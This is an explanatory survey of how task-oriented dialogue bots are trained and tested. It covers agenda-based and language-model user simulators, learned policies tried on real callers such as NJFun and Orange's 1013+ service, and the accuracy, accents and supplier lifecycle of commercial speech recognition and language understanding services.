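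### Is the simulator easier to write than the bot?

An agenda-based simulator is a hand-written program, and Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) asked in *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* what a builder gains by writing one. If the task is simple, the builder could write the bot directly. A realistic simulator for a complex task needs a lot of domain knowledge, as the bot does, and may be no easier to write and maintain than the bot's rules.

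A simulated customer does not need to know the company's refund rules, and the same agenda mechanism served all three PyDial domains with different lists of details. Random combinations of goals and habits can also produce conversations that a designer would never have thought to write. But a designer who forgets about bicycles when writing a flow will probably also forget them when writing the simulator, so the policy will not learn to handle customers with bicycles even if it trains on millions of simulated customers.

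As an alternative, Li and colleagues trained three policies on recorded human conversations, without a simulator. They then tested the policies on simulated users. These policies completed 81.6%, 86.3% and 87.4% of tasks, compared with 81.7% for GDPL and 57.4% for a standard reinforcement-learning policy with a hand-set reward. GDPL did no better than imitation even though it had been trained on the simulator used for the test. Its score here is far above the 54.1% in Takanobu and colleagues' comparison, probably in large part because Li and colleagues' bots exchanged abstract acts with the simulator instead of sentences, which can be misunderstood.

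To use imitation, a company needs recorded conversations and someone to label them, though a modest number can be enough. With a tenth of the recorded conversations, one of Li and colleagues' methods still completed 70.4% of tasks, whereas GDPL, which also learns from recordings, completed 21.2%.

The researchers then showed people pairs of finished conversations and asked which bot gave the better experience. People chose GDPL 51 times and the policy with the highest simulated success rate, 87.4%, 39 times, with 10 ties. Li and colleagues attribute this result to the second policy adding information that nobody had asked for, which the success rate does not penalise. The margin is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that people preferred the policy that led by almost six points in simulated success.

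### Which side the method favours

Some features of these experiments help learned policies, most importantly that the same simulator usually both trains and tests the policy. The policy can therefore exploit habits of the simulator that no customer has. Lin and colleagues' reward bonus is designed to do this, and ordinary training can do it by accident. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of training policies with simulators.

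Researchers also put much more effort into the learned policies. Casanueva and colleagues searched over network sizes and exploration rates for their neural policies but describe no tuning of the hand-written policy to improve its reward. Paek had warned about this kind of unfair comparison. A few hours spent shortening the hand-written policy's conversations might have eliminated DQN's wins on reward, and perhaps some of Feudal's.

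Other features of these experiments help the hand-written rules. The simulated customers' requests are built from the same slots the bot uses, so a designer can write rules for most of what they will say. None of them makes a request that doesn't fit the slots, such as "whichever is cheaper, as long as I'm home for tea". The domains are also small. In error-free conversations about Cambridge restaurants, the hand-written policy succeeded every time, so a learned policy could only improve on it by shortening the conversation. Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are very constrained compared with those of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A company with hundreds of products and exceptions might get a different result.

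The learned policies lost in 2017 even though these biases favoured them, since they had trained on the test simulator and for the test's reward. Their loss is therefore fairly strong evidence against the methods of that time. FeudalGain won with the same advantages, so its result is weaker evidence. Neither result is much evidence of how a policy trained with today's methods would perform in a large domain.

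### Language models as simulated customers

Developers can now give a language model a description of a customer and let it improvise. This removes most of the work of writing a simulator. The simulated customer can say anything, but it may not say what a real customer would. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language-model agent handles orders for a shop or bookings for an airline.

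In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, and had 31 language-model simulators play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which Zhou and colleagues call "easy mode". The simulators supplied order numbers and other details before the agent asked, and responded to mistakes by politely trying something else. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people.

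The researchers combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulator matched people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Apart from OpenAI's models, more capable models did not reliably match people better, so newer models may not close the gap by themselves. In a small test on 50 tasks, instructions based on the findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

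Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's database check, people judged 70.6% to be successful. Some had probably accepted a different but reasonable solution, or a correct refusal, and others may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong thing.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who tested each of two policies with a different simulator could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement.

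They also gave people in four countries 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were the agent's success rates with a simulator, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with people in the United States was 45.2%, but at the individual levels the success rates with people and with the simulator differed by 15.1 points on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks at the 60% level. Part of the first difference is a statistical artefact, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five by bad luck will tend to do better on the next try. Luck of that kind does not readily explain the drop at the 60% level.

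The simulator also represented some customers better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between the simulator and people was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that relied on the simulator would underestimate how badly its bot served the second group.

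Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) went back to the agenda in *ARGUS*. They observed that language-model simulators forget parts of their goal or reveal things too early. Their simulator keeps the goal on a stack like the one from 2007. At each turn, a language model uses a fixed set of commands to add, remove or change items on the stack, then writes the customer's next message from the result. On shop tasks, this raised a score for sticking to the goal and instructions from 73.1% to 91.3% with the largest model they tried.

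The agent's success rate did not reliably reflect these improvements in the simulator. On airline tasks, the same change raised the simulator's score from 75.1% to 87.0%, while the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. Zheng and colleagues point out that a simulator can help the agent by breaking its own instructions, for instance by volunteering a detail it should have held back. However, their score, which a language model assigns, only measures how well the simulator follows its script, so a simulator can score perfectly and still be far more patient than a real customer.

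Simulated users who nearly always give complete answers are a bigger problem for a learned policy than for a hand-written one. The designer of a hand-written flow can add a branch for the caller who answers "What day and time?" with just "Wednesday", even if no simulated user does. A policy trained on these simulated users has few chances to learn to ask for missing details.

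## Learned policies tried on real users

A policy can learn how customers behave from conversations with them, but each training conversation takes somebody's time, and trying actions at random can waste a lot of it. Researchers who trained task-oriented policies on people therefore wrote most of the policy by hand and left only a few decisions to training.

### NJFun, a telephone guide to New Jersey

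NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey, such as visiting a museum, a winery or a zoo. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers trained it at AT&T, in an experiment they had published by 2002.

The bot needed to know an activity, a place and a time of day. The designers fixed the order of the questions, allowed at most two attempts at each and decided when the bot would search its database. The bot could choose only whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or request a particular detail, and whether to confirm a detail or move on.

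The learning method used seven variables to describe the conversation, including the detail the bot was working on, the recogniser's confidence and any earlier trouble. These gave 62 possible states. In 42 of them the bot had a choice between two actions, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

During training, the bot chose between the two actions at random. The designers kept this safe by never giving it a bad option. The learner in Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's earlier simulations could say goodbye at the start of a call and had to learn that this was a mistake, but NJFun did not have that option. The designers also worded the prompts to make sense in any order and checked that the bot could complete every task whichever options it picked. A caller might have to answer an unnecessary question, but the call would still lead to a search.

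In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees from outside the project tried up to six set tasks each, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. This produced 311 complete conversations. The software estimated the transition probabilities by counting what happened in them. If the bot had confirmed a place 20 times in some state and 15 of those calls had moved to the same next state, the estimate for that transition would be 15/20. The reward was 1 if the bot searched for exactly the three details in the task and −1 otherwise. An algorithm then computed the best policy for this model of callers.

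The bot had so few choices that 311 conversations were enough for it to visit all but eight states at least ten times. It opened with the narrow question 155 times and the open one 156 times.

The learned policy starts with an open question and usually asks a narrower one if that fails. It mostly confirms details when the recogniser's confidence is low, but how low depends on the detail and on what has happened in the call. Singh and colleagues write that they would not have predicted how it changes its questions after a failure. They tested the policy on 21 other employees in 124 conversations.

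| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Correct details, with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| "It was easy to find the place" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Would use NJFun regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |
| Task completed, first two tasks | 66% | 55% | Not significant |
| Task completed, last four tasks | 46% | 69% | Below 0.001 |

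If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap in completion at least this large about 6% of the time. The partial-credit measure also improved, so the gain is probably real, though its size is uncertain. None of the users' ratings changed significantly.

The last two rows show that people did better with the learned policy once they had some practice, while beginners, if anything, did worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits experienced users because most of its training calls came from people who had already done a task or two. Another possible explanation is that the bot kept changing its behaviour during the training phase, even within a call, whereas the test users met the same policy every time and could get used to it. Some of the gain may therefore come from consistency, which a hand-written policy also provides. Either way, a railway whose customers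 phone once or twice a year should give more weight to the results from the first two tasks.

### Would a hand-written policy have done as well?

Nobody would install a bot that chooses at random, so the more useful comparison is with a policy that a designer might pick. Singh and colleagues considered five such policies but did not try them on new callers. Instead they searched the training data. Because the bot had chosen at random, any conversation in which all its choices happened to match a given policy is a fair trial of that policy. The average rewards convert to these completion rates:

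| Policy | Matching conversations | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions, never confirms | 11 | 46% |
| Narrow questions, always confirms | 5 | 20% |
| Open questions, never confirms | 15 | 40% |
| Open questions, always confirms | 11 | 64% |
| Mixture of question types | 13 | 46% |
| Learned policy | 12 | 83% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the learned policy outperforms several standard ones, although its lead over "open questions, always confirms" was not significant. The 83% is too high, because the algorithm selected this policy for choices that had worked well in these same conversations. With new users it completed 64% of tasks, the same as the estimate for the best hand-picked policy. That estimate comes from only 11 conversations, so the true figure could be from roughly 30% to 90%. NJFun is good evidence that learning from a few hundred conversations can improve on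 random choices among sensible options, but it doesn't show whether the learned policy was better than a careful designer's first attempt.

### Orange's service for broken phone lines

In October 2009 Orange began using a learning dialogue system with paying customers on its 1013+ service, which took calls about faults on French landlines. The bot asked what was wrong, ran automatic tests on the line and, if it found a fault, tried to book a technician. If the bot and the caller could not agree on a time, it transferred the call to a person. Putois, Laroche and Bretier (2010), in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation*, call it the first commercial spoken dialogue system with online learning, meaning it updated its policy after every call. They report about 8,000 appointments a week in one passage and about 8,000 calls a month in another, so it is unclear how many calls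 their results are based on.

Designers still drew the flow in a graphical tool, but they could now insert alternatives at chosen points, and the learning software selected only among those alternatives. For example, the bot could offer a time or ask the caller to suggest one. It could say "I", say "we" or use an impersonal style, and it could vary the wording or intonation of a sentence.

The method came from *Hybridisation of expertise and reinforcement learning in dialogue systems* (Laroche, Putois and Bouchon-Meunier, 2009). The paper's example is a welcome message made up of a greeting, optional help and a question. With three versions of each part, there are 27 possible messages, but a learner that makes a separate decision for each part has only nine options to assess. The designer lists the variables that matter for each decision, such as the caller's region and age for the greeting,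 and the learner uses only those.

Separate decisions create a problem with blame. Suppose the bot opens a call well and then spoils it with a bad question. The failure should not count heavily against the opening. Laroche and colleagues therefore give each past call a compliance score *c*. For every later decision in the call, they take the estimated value of the option the bot chose and subtract that of the option it now considers best. The sum of these differences, with a discount for later decisions, is zero if the bot would make the same choices today and negative otherwise. The estimated value of an option is then a weighted average over past calls:

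*Q* = Σ *r* e^(τ*c*) / Σ e^(τ*c*)

Here *r* is the reward that followed the decision, and τ sets how quickly out-of-date calls lose influence. Suppose two calls began with the same greeting. In one, the bot earned 30 points and its later choices matched today's policy, so the call's weight is 1. In the other, the bot earned nothing after asking a question that it now rates 5 points below the best one. With τ = 0.2, that call's weight is e⁻¹, or 0.37. The greeting's value is 30/1.37, or about 22, compared with 15 for a plain average. On an artificial problem, the method learned up to 20 times faster than Q-learning, a standard algorithm.

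For 1013+, a booked appointment earned 30 points, a transfer to a person earned 10, and a caller hanging up earned nothing. The bot lost a point each time it failed to hear or understand. While it was choosing at random, it booked appointments on 51% of calls and transferred about 36%. After learning, it booked appointments on 70% of calls and transferred about 20%.

By these figures, roughly 13% of calls had neither outcome at the start and 10% at the end, so most of the gain came from calls that would otherwise have gone to an operator. That saves Orange money but matters less to callers, many of whom would presumably have got their appointment from the operator.

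The bot learned to use the impersonal style and to offer times itself. When it asked callers to suggest a time, many hesitated or talked it over with someone in the room, and the recogniser made more mistakes. Both preferences are simple enough for an ordinary A/B test to find, and a designer could then write them into the flow. But learning during live calls moves callers towards the better option as soon as the evidence starts to favour it.

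It also means that customers get worse service when an experiment fails. On day 20 the average score dropped because Orange had added new servers, each of which had to learn from scratch. By the second month they had learned the same policy as the older servers, which makes it less likely that the first result was luck. But Orange compared the learned policy only with random choices among the same alternatives, and Putois and colleagues give no completion rate for an earlier hand-written version.

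### What the designers could still see

Orange's tool displayed the results on the dialogue flow. For one wording of an appointment offer, 11.78% of callers gave no answer in time. Of the answers the bot recognised, 80% accepted the time, 13.33% refused it and 6.67% could not be interpreted. A designer could click on another wording and see its figures in the same place. The tool could also raise an alert when a figure differed from what the designer expected.

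The service still met the industry's demand for VUI completeness, because developers could inspect every branch and the bot could not invent a new one. They only lost the ability to predict which approved option a caller would hear, and once the bot had settled on one, they could see it on the screen. They then removed the options that scored badly and wrote new ones to try. According to Putois and colleagues, the tool let them develop five main alternatives in less than a month, whereas one had previously taken a month and a half.

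In both NJFun and 1013+, the designers approved a short list of actions for each decision, which limited both the harm a bad choice could do and the number of calls needed to find a good one. Software could also detect whether a call had succeeded, because the researchers had set the task themselves in NJFun and Orange's callers had to accept an appointment time explicitly. An accepted appointment is still an imperfect measure of success, since the technician may not turn up or may fail to repair the line.

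The short list also limits what a bot can learn. If no designer thought of callers who are out at work all day, training cannot add the option of an evening appointment. Many commercial jobs also lack a clear result.

Two successes are also a small sample, and probably one biased toward good results. The people who built each system published its results, and Putois and Laroche (2010) subtitled their report on 1013+, *Online Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, "The Story of a Commercial Deployment Success". A company that trained a policy and then went back to its old flow would have little reason to publish a paper about it. Even Orange's own developers later kept choosing simpler systems.

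### Conversations without a task

Two larger projects used reinforcement learning for open-ended talk. MILABOT was a Montreal team's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university chatbots that could discuss popular topics. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team built it from 22 programs that could each propose a reply. Some filled in hand-written templates, some looked up facts and others composed replies with neural networks. A few fixed answers, such as the bot's name, took priority. Otherwise, a learned policy picked one of the proposals.

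The team randomly assigned Alexa users to policies and asked them to rate the conversation from 1 to 5. The first test compared five learned policies with a simple rule, which used a fact-finding service when it had an answer and a template program otherwise. The team then tested two of the learned policies further.

| Dates in 2017 | Simple rule | Policy trained in simulation | Policy trained on recorded conversations |
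|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 6 August | 2.86 | 3.15 | 2.86 |
| 6 to 15 August | Not tested | 2.92 | 3.06 |
| 15 to 21 August | Not tested | 3.06 | 3.03 |

In the first test, which had about 200 users for each policy, the score of 3.15 was significantly better than the others by a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.06 for its lead over the simple rule, and this score was the best of five attempts. The later tests found no significant difference between the two learned policies. They left out the simple rule, so they could not confirm that learning had beaten it.

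The simulation-trained policy's score fell by 0.23 from one week to the next, nearly as much as its original lead over the rule. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience had changed. The summer holidays were ending, so fewer children were calling, and more of the remaining users had tried rival bots and expected more. The team also discarded every conversation the user did not rate, and they acknowledge that users who gave no rating were probably less satisfied.

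*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that Google trained to hold conversations about animals in Google Assistant, its voice assistant. Separate programs propose things to say next, such as a fact about lions, the sound of a penguin or a quiz question. The policy picks one, then picks from new proposals until it has a full reply. A dozen paid raters held about 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and scored what it said from −3 to 7, and Google used those scores as the reward.

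In December 2021 and January 2022, Cohen and colleagues tested eight reinforcement-learning policies on Assistant users, comparing them with a policy trained to choose the best immediate response. The test did not include a hand-written policy. The most successful version made conversations 30% longer. Users said things like "thank you" 32% more often and things like "stop" 18% less often. They also turned down the bot's suggestions more than twice as often, partly because it made more of them. Google then released this version to all users of the animal feature.

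Paid raters had given the same version the lowest score of any policy, 5.17. The policy they scored highest, at 6.53, did not make conversations with the public any longer, and negative remarks rose by 27%. Cohen and colleagues think that raters judged each reply on its own and may have carried on with conversations that ordinary users would have abandoned. If so, the raters' scores could be used as a reward for training but were a misleading guide to which policy to release.

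User ratings and conversation length are weaker evidence than a completed task. The database shows whether a caller has a ticket to Norwich, regardless of the caller's mood. Ratings depend on which users give them and what those users expected. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it or that the bot keeps misunderstanding. For a railway bot, conversations that are 30% longer would normally count as a fault, and the usual reward would deduct points for them.

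Google's system and MILABOT also had less restricted action sets than Orange's. Google's developers chose which programs could make suggestions, and some of those programs quoted websites word for word. Several of MILABOT's programs wrote new sentences that nobody had approved. That may be acceptable in a chat about films, but a company could not approve such a bot's replies about refunds in advance.

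### Pittsburgh bus callers

The Spoken Dialog Challenge of 2010 tested different teams' systems on the same task with the same public. An automated system from Carnegie Mellon University had answered evening calls about Pittsburgh buses since 2005, and three newcomers joined it in the challenge. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that speech researchers first tried all four systems in set scenarios. One of them, a student's class project, performed poorly and dropped out. The other three then took turns answering calls from the public, two days at a time, during July and August.

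| System | Completed, researchers | Completed, public | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, public | Average public call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 111 seconds |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% | 80 seconds |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% | 126 seconds |

SYS3 was clearly the best with researchers, but it fell by almost 25 points with the public and finished behind SYS4. It asked for the fewest confirmations and had the shortest calls. SYS4 was the slowest and most rigid system, always collecting one detail at a time. The two systems misrecognised about the same share of words when researchers called, but SYS3 made many more errors with the public. Black and colleagues think SYS4's narrow questions probably helped by leading callers to answers that were easier to recognise. Researchers may need less of that guidance. Each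 system took at least 430 public calls, far more than in NJFun's test, but the teams also used different recognisers.

The challenge included both conventional and statistical systems, but Black and colleagues do not say which were which, so its results cannot be used to rank the two approaches. Members of the competing teams wrote the report, though they released the recordings and success judgements for others to check.

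People had to make those judgements by hand, and the rules were debatable. An answer counted as correct if the stop was within 15 minutes' walk of the one requested and the bus was within an hour of the requested time. If a caller asked for a bus to the airport from a stop that had none, "no" was strictly correct but much less useful than directions to a stop two blocks away. To train a policy on these calls, a team would have had to settle such cases and then write software that could recognise them.

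Williams (2012), in *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems*, describes AT&T's entry, which also asked for one detail at a time. Its tracker estimated probabilities for the route, the stops and the time, but a hand-written policy chose the next action, using thresholds the designers had picked. The system received 779 calls in summer 2010, and a revised version received 1,037 in winter 2011–12.

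Williams compared the tracker's best guess with the recogniser's latest one. In 2010 the tracker was 8.6 percentage points more accurate than the recogniser on the day of travel and 5.9 points more accurate on the bus route, but less accurate on the time. In the revised version, its advantage on routes shrank to 0.6 points, and it was 2.3 points less accurate on the day, though few callers had to give one.

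One of the main causes was that recognition errors often repeat. A recogniser that mistakes "Norwich" for "Harwich" may well do so again when the caller repeats the name, but the tracker treats each attempt as independent evidence. The tracker then becomes more confident in the wrong station, and even a perfect policy would have less reason to ask.

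## Speech recognition and language understanding bought off the shelf

A railway that writes its own dialogue policy usually rents a speech recogniser from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or a specialist such as Deepgram rather than building one. It cannot read or edit the rented model, so even builders who insist on controlling the policy have little control over the component that supplies its input.

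### Why the recogniser is easier to buy than the policy

All buyers of speech recognition want an accurate transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the caller said. If a caller says "a train from Cambridge to Norwich on Wednesday" and the transcript has "Harwich" instead of "Norwich", that is one error in eight words, or 12.5%. A bank and a railway would agree on that count, so a supplier can build one recogniser for both, and buyers can compare suppliers on the same recordings. Scoring a dialogue policy that handles refunds, however, requires knowing the company's refund rules.

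A supplier can also pool speech from many customers. In 2018 Google gave customers access to an improved model for phone calls if they let it use their recordings. By Google's own comparison, reported by 9to5Google, this model made 54% fewer errors than its basic one. Recordings of a railway's callers can help a bank's recogniser because both get calls on bad lines and from people with regional accents, but the bank's procedure for a lost card is no use to the railway.

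Language understanding is only partly bought off the shelf. The intents are specific to the company, so the builder writes example sentences for each one, and the supplier provides a model that generalises from them. Price and convenience also affect the choice of supplier. *An Adaptive Conversational Bot Framework* (2018) describes a team that picked LUIS, Microsoft's service at the time, partly because it fitted their other software. LUIS cost $1.50 per thousand text requests, compared with $2 for Google's Dialogflow and $2.50 for IBM's Watson. The team also noted that both rivals had failed a test case, but this is weak evidence of accuracy for a component that every conversation depends on.

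### Intents are easier than details

Liu, Eshghi and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (2019). They asked crowd workers to phrase requests to a home robot, labelled the requests with 64 intents and 54 types of detail, and used about 11,000 of them to train and test four services. F1 combines the share of a service's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

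| Service, as of March 2018 | F1 for intents | F1 for details |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow | 0.864 | 0.743 |
| LUIS | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| Watson | 0.882 | 0.488 |

Rasa, the fourth service, was about level with Dialogflow and LUIS overall. Watson detected many details that weren't there, though IBM had just added a feature for this that Liu and colleagues did not test. None of the services took earlier turns into account, which makes a one-word answer such as "Wednesday" harder to interpret. All three services in the table were better at identifying intents than details, though the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

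Mistakes in details can also hurt a system's performance more than wrong intents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) found this in *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, when they introduced different kinds of understanding error into a system with a learned policy. A likely reason is that callers notice a wrong intent quickly. Someone who asks for a refund will object if the bot asks where they want to travel, but if the bot has the wrong day, its next few questions may all sound sensible.

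More recent systems also have most trouble with details. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested financial voice assistants with British speakers and found that, even with clean audio, 21.9% of the requests the assistants sent to the bank's software were wrong. About a third of these failures had the wrong time period, while only 0.7% had the wrong financial measure.

The word error rate can hide this problem because it gives every word the same weight. One recogniser in that test got 49.8% of words wrong when other speech overlapped with the customer's, yet 67% of the resulting requests were exactly right. Most of its errors were added filler, and it usually got words such as "groceries" right. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench* that a transcript can also have a nearly perfect word error rate but be useless for a booking because one character in the code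 is wrong. Across seven voice agents with separate recognisers, they found a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy on names, codes and dates and the share of tasks completed. The agents also used different language models, so transcription may not explain all of that correlation. The result does fit the earlier simulations in which better understanding helped far more than a change of policy.

### Accents and short answers

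In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded 128.6 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents and tested 12 recognisers that anyone can download. The average word error rate was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for General American, 11.7% for British, 14.1% for Scottish and 14.8% for Singaporean. Error rates for the recogniser with the lowest average still ranged from 4.7% for Australians to 11.1% for Scots. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so a few who were hard to understand could have affected a group's result. The audio was also clearer than on an ordinary phone line.

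Names and numbers are even harder to recognise. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which covers African accents, reports word error rates above 40% for most models on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. A railway that tests its recogniser only on head-office staff could badly misjudge how many customers the recogniser will fail.

General recognisers also make more errors on short answers. *Voice of India* (2026) tested recognisers on speech from across India and found that Amazon's word error rate was 10.45% for utterances longer than five seconds and 18.74% for those under two seconds. Microsoft's rose by a similar amount. This affects bots that ask one narrow question at a time, because they get mostly short answers. A bot that asks "Which station?" and sends the reply to a general recogniser also lacks the strict grammar of allowed answers that helped older phone systems.

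### Five details in one booking

Suppose a booking needs five details, and the bot interprets each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right in 77% of conversations (0.95⁵). To get all five right in 95% of conversations, it would need to interpret each detail correctly about 99% of the time.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain calls. If half the callers have a clear line and 99% accuracy, and the other half have 91%, the average is still 95%. About 79% of all conversations are then free of errors, slightly more than before. But the error-free share is 95% for the first group and only 62% for the second, so some callers can get very poor service even when the average is high.

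The bot can catch many of these errors by reading back the details it is least sure of. Take 1,000 invented details with 50 errors among them. There are 20 errors in the 50 details with confidence scores below 0.60, 15 in the 100 details between 0.60 and 0.80, 8 in the 150 between 0.80 and 0.90, and 7 in the remaining 700. If callers correct every error that the bot reads back, the choice of threshold has these effects:

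| Bot confirms details scored below | Confirmations per conversation | Errors left per 1,000 details | Conversations with no error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Never confirms) | 0 | 50 | 77% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 30 | 86% |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 15 | 93% |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 7 | 97% |
| (Always confirms) | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The first 50 confirmations catch one error for every 2.5 questions, but the last 700 catch only one for every 100, which most callers would find maddening. Where to stop depends on how bad a wrong ticket is compared with taking more of a caller's time. The bottom row is also too optimistic, because some callers say "yes" without listening and the recogniser can mishear a "no".

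### What the buyer can set

The usefulness of a threshold depends on the scores it applies to. In 2018, LUIS and Watson returned a confidence score for each detail, Rasa scored only the intent, and Dialogflow returned a single overall score. With Dialogflow's score alone, a bot could detect that it might have misunderstood "Norwich on Wednesday" but could not determine whether to confirm the station or the day.

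Builders can also supply vocabulary. *A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020) found that LUIS and Rasa were better at extracting details when given a list of possible values, while Watson and Dialogflow were better when they had to predict the details from context. A railway can list all its stations, so the first result should matter more for station names than for descriptions of lost bags, which it can't list in full.

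Some services let the customer choose a model version. According to Microsoft's *Model lifecycle*, requests to its ready-made language features go to the latest version unless the customer names another, and results may change between versions. A customer can stay on an older version until Microsoft retires it.

An update to the recogniser can change a bot's behaviour even if nobody edits its flow. Suppose a new model makes fewer mistakes but gives lower confidence scores. A bot that asks callers to confirm anything scored below 0.80 will then ask more often. Callers will find it slower, and the railway may get more complaints. The builder can catch this by running a set of recorded calls through each new version, provided the supplier gives some warning of the update.

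### Updates and retirements

Google Cloud's *Migration status* describes a plan to gradually send Dialogflow customers' audio to newer speech recognition models without changing the model names their code uses. Google suspended the plan in July 2024, before moving any projects automatically. Customers could still switch early and test the new models.

It did automatically upgrade the language models behind Dialogflow's generative features, such as playbooks. In its *Dialogflow release notes* for 7 August 2025, Google Cloud announced that Gemini 2.0 Flash would replace three older Gemini models on 1 September, and advised customers to test it early. A correction on 4 September listed Gemini 2.5 Flash as the replacement for most features, so customers who had followed the August advice had tested the wrong model for those features.

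Suppliers also close services entirely. Microsoft announced the end of LUIS in 2022. Its *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* (2025) said that the website for editing LUIS models would close on 31 October 2025 and the service itself on 31 March 2026. Microsoft now confirms that all LUIS requests fail. It had told customers to move to the successor, Conversational Language Understanding, but will retire that too on 31 March 2029, so a railway that followed this advice gets about three years between the two closures.

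A company can lose a service that it uses through another supplier's software. Amazon ended the first version of Lex, its chatbot service, on 15 September 2025. Customers of Genesys, which sells call-centre software, could include Lex bots as steps in their hand-written call flows. Genesys' *Deprecation* (2025) gave them five and a half months' notice that these steps would stop working. Although the customers' designers had full control over the order of the steps, they could not keep the Lex steps working once Amazon ended that version.

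Some changes are less disruptive. Parloa's *August 2025* (2025) announced a new language-understanding model for the company's rule-based bots. Customers could keep the old model for a while, and their existing material worked with both. Parloa reported improvements on every measure in its own tests, but a customer with unusual product names would still need to check that the new model handles them.

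Newer services can also handle small decisions that used to be part of the dialogue policy. AWS's *Amazon Lex now supports LLMs as the primary option* (2025) gives the example of a customer who says, "I need help with my flight," after which the language model generates a question about whether they want to check its status, upgrade or change it. The designer doesn't have to write a branch for this, but a supplier's model now determines one of the bot's questions.

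### Chained voice agents and speech-to-speech models

The newest voice agents either chain a separate speech recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser, or use a single speech-to-speech model. With a single model, the builder buys most of the conversational system as one component.

OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommends the chained design when a builder needs to see or replace each stage, for example to store the transcript and run policy checks before the bot replies. An earlier version of the guide suggested it for customer support and jobs with many approvals. OpenAI also sells GPT-Live, a speech model that can listen while it talks and passes reasoning and function calls to a separate system. The builder's software still controls permissions and business records.

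*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-Live with two chained agents built on the toolkits Pipecat and LiveKit. The researchers work for a freight company that wants a bot to negotiate prices with truckers. They played every agent the same recordings of one speaker, in telephone-quality audio, over 77 calls each.

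| Agent | Word error rate | Errors on sums of money | Median wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat (chained) | 6.03% | 13.01% | 2.6 seconds |
| LiveKit (chained) | 4.93% | 12.61% | 3.1 seconds |
| GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% | 2.4 seconds |

GPT-Live's advantage on sums of money is large, though each figure comes from only 111 to 140 sums. Both chained agents used the same Deepgram recogniser, so another recogniser might have narrowed the gap without any change of design. In one recording the trucker corrects himself from 18,000 pesos to 18,500, but the chained agents usually carried on with 18,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues could trace the mistake to the recogniser because the transcript lacked the word for "five hundred". The chained design makes this kind of inspection easy, although the chained agents also made more errors.

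The difference in delay was much smaller than suppliers' figures suggest. LiveKit's *Voice agent architecture* says that chained agents can respond in under 1 second and speech-to-speech models in under 0.5. OpenAI publishes a figure of about 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live. GPT-Live's own timestamps in the test also gave 0.8 seconds, but they left out about 1.4 seconds that the audio and data spent in the network and OpenAI's service. GPT-Live's lead over Pipecat was small enough to be due to chance, and Pipecat had the benefit of running on the same computer as the test program. Looking something up or checking a price added about a second in every design.

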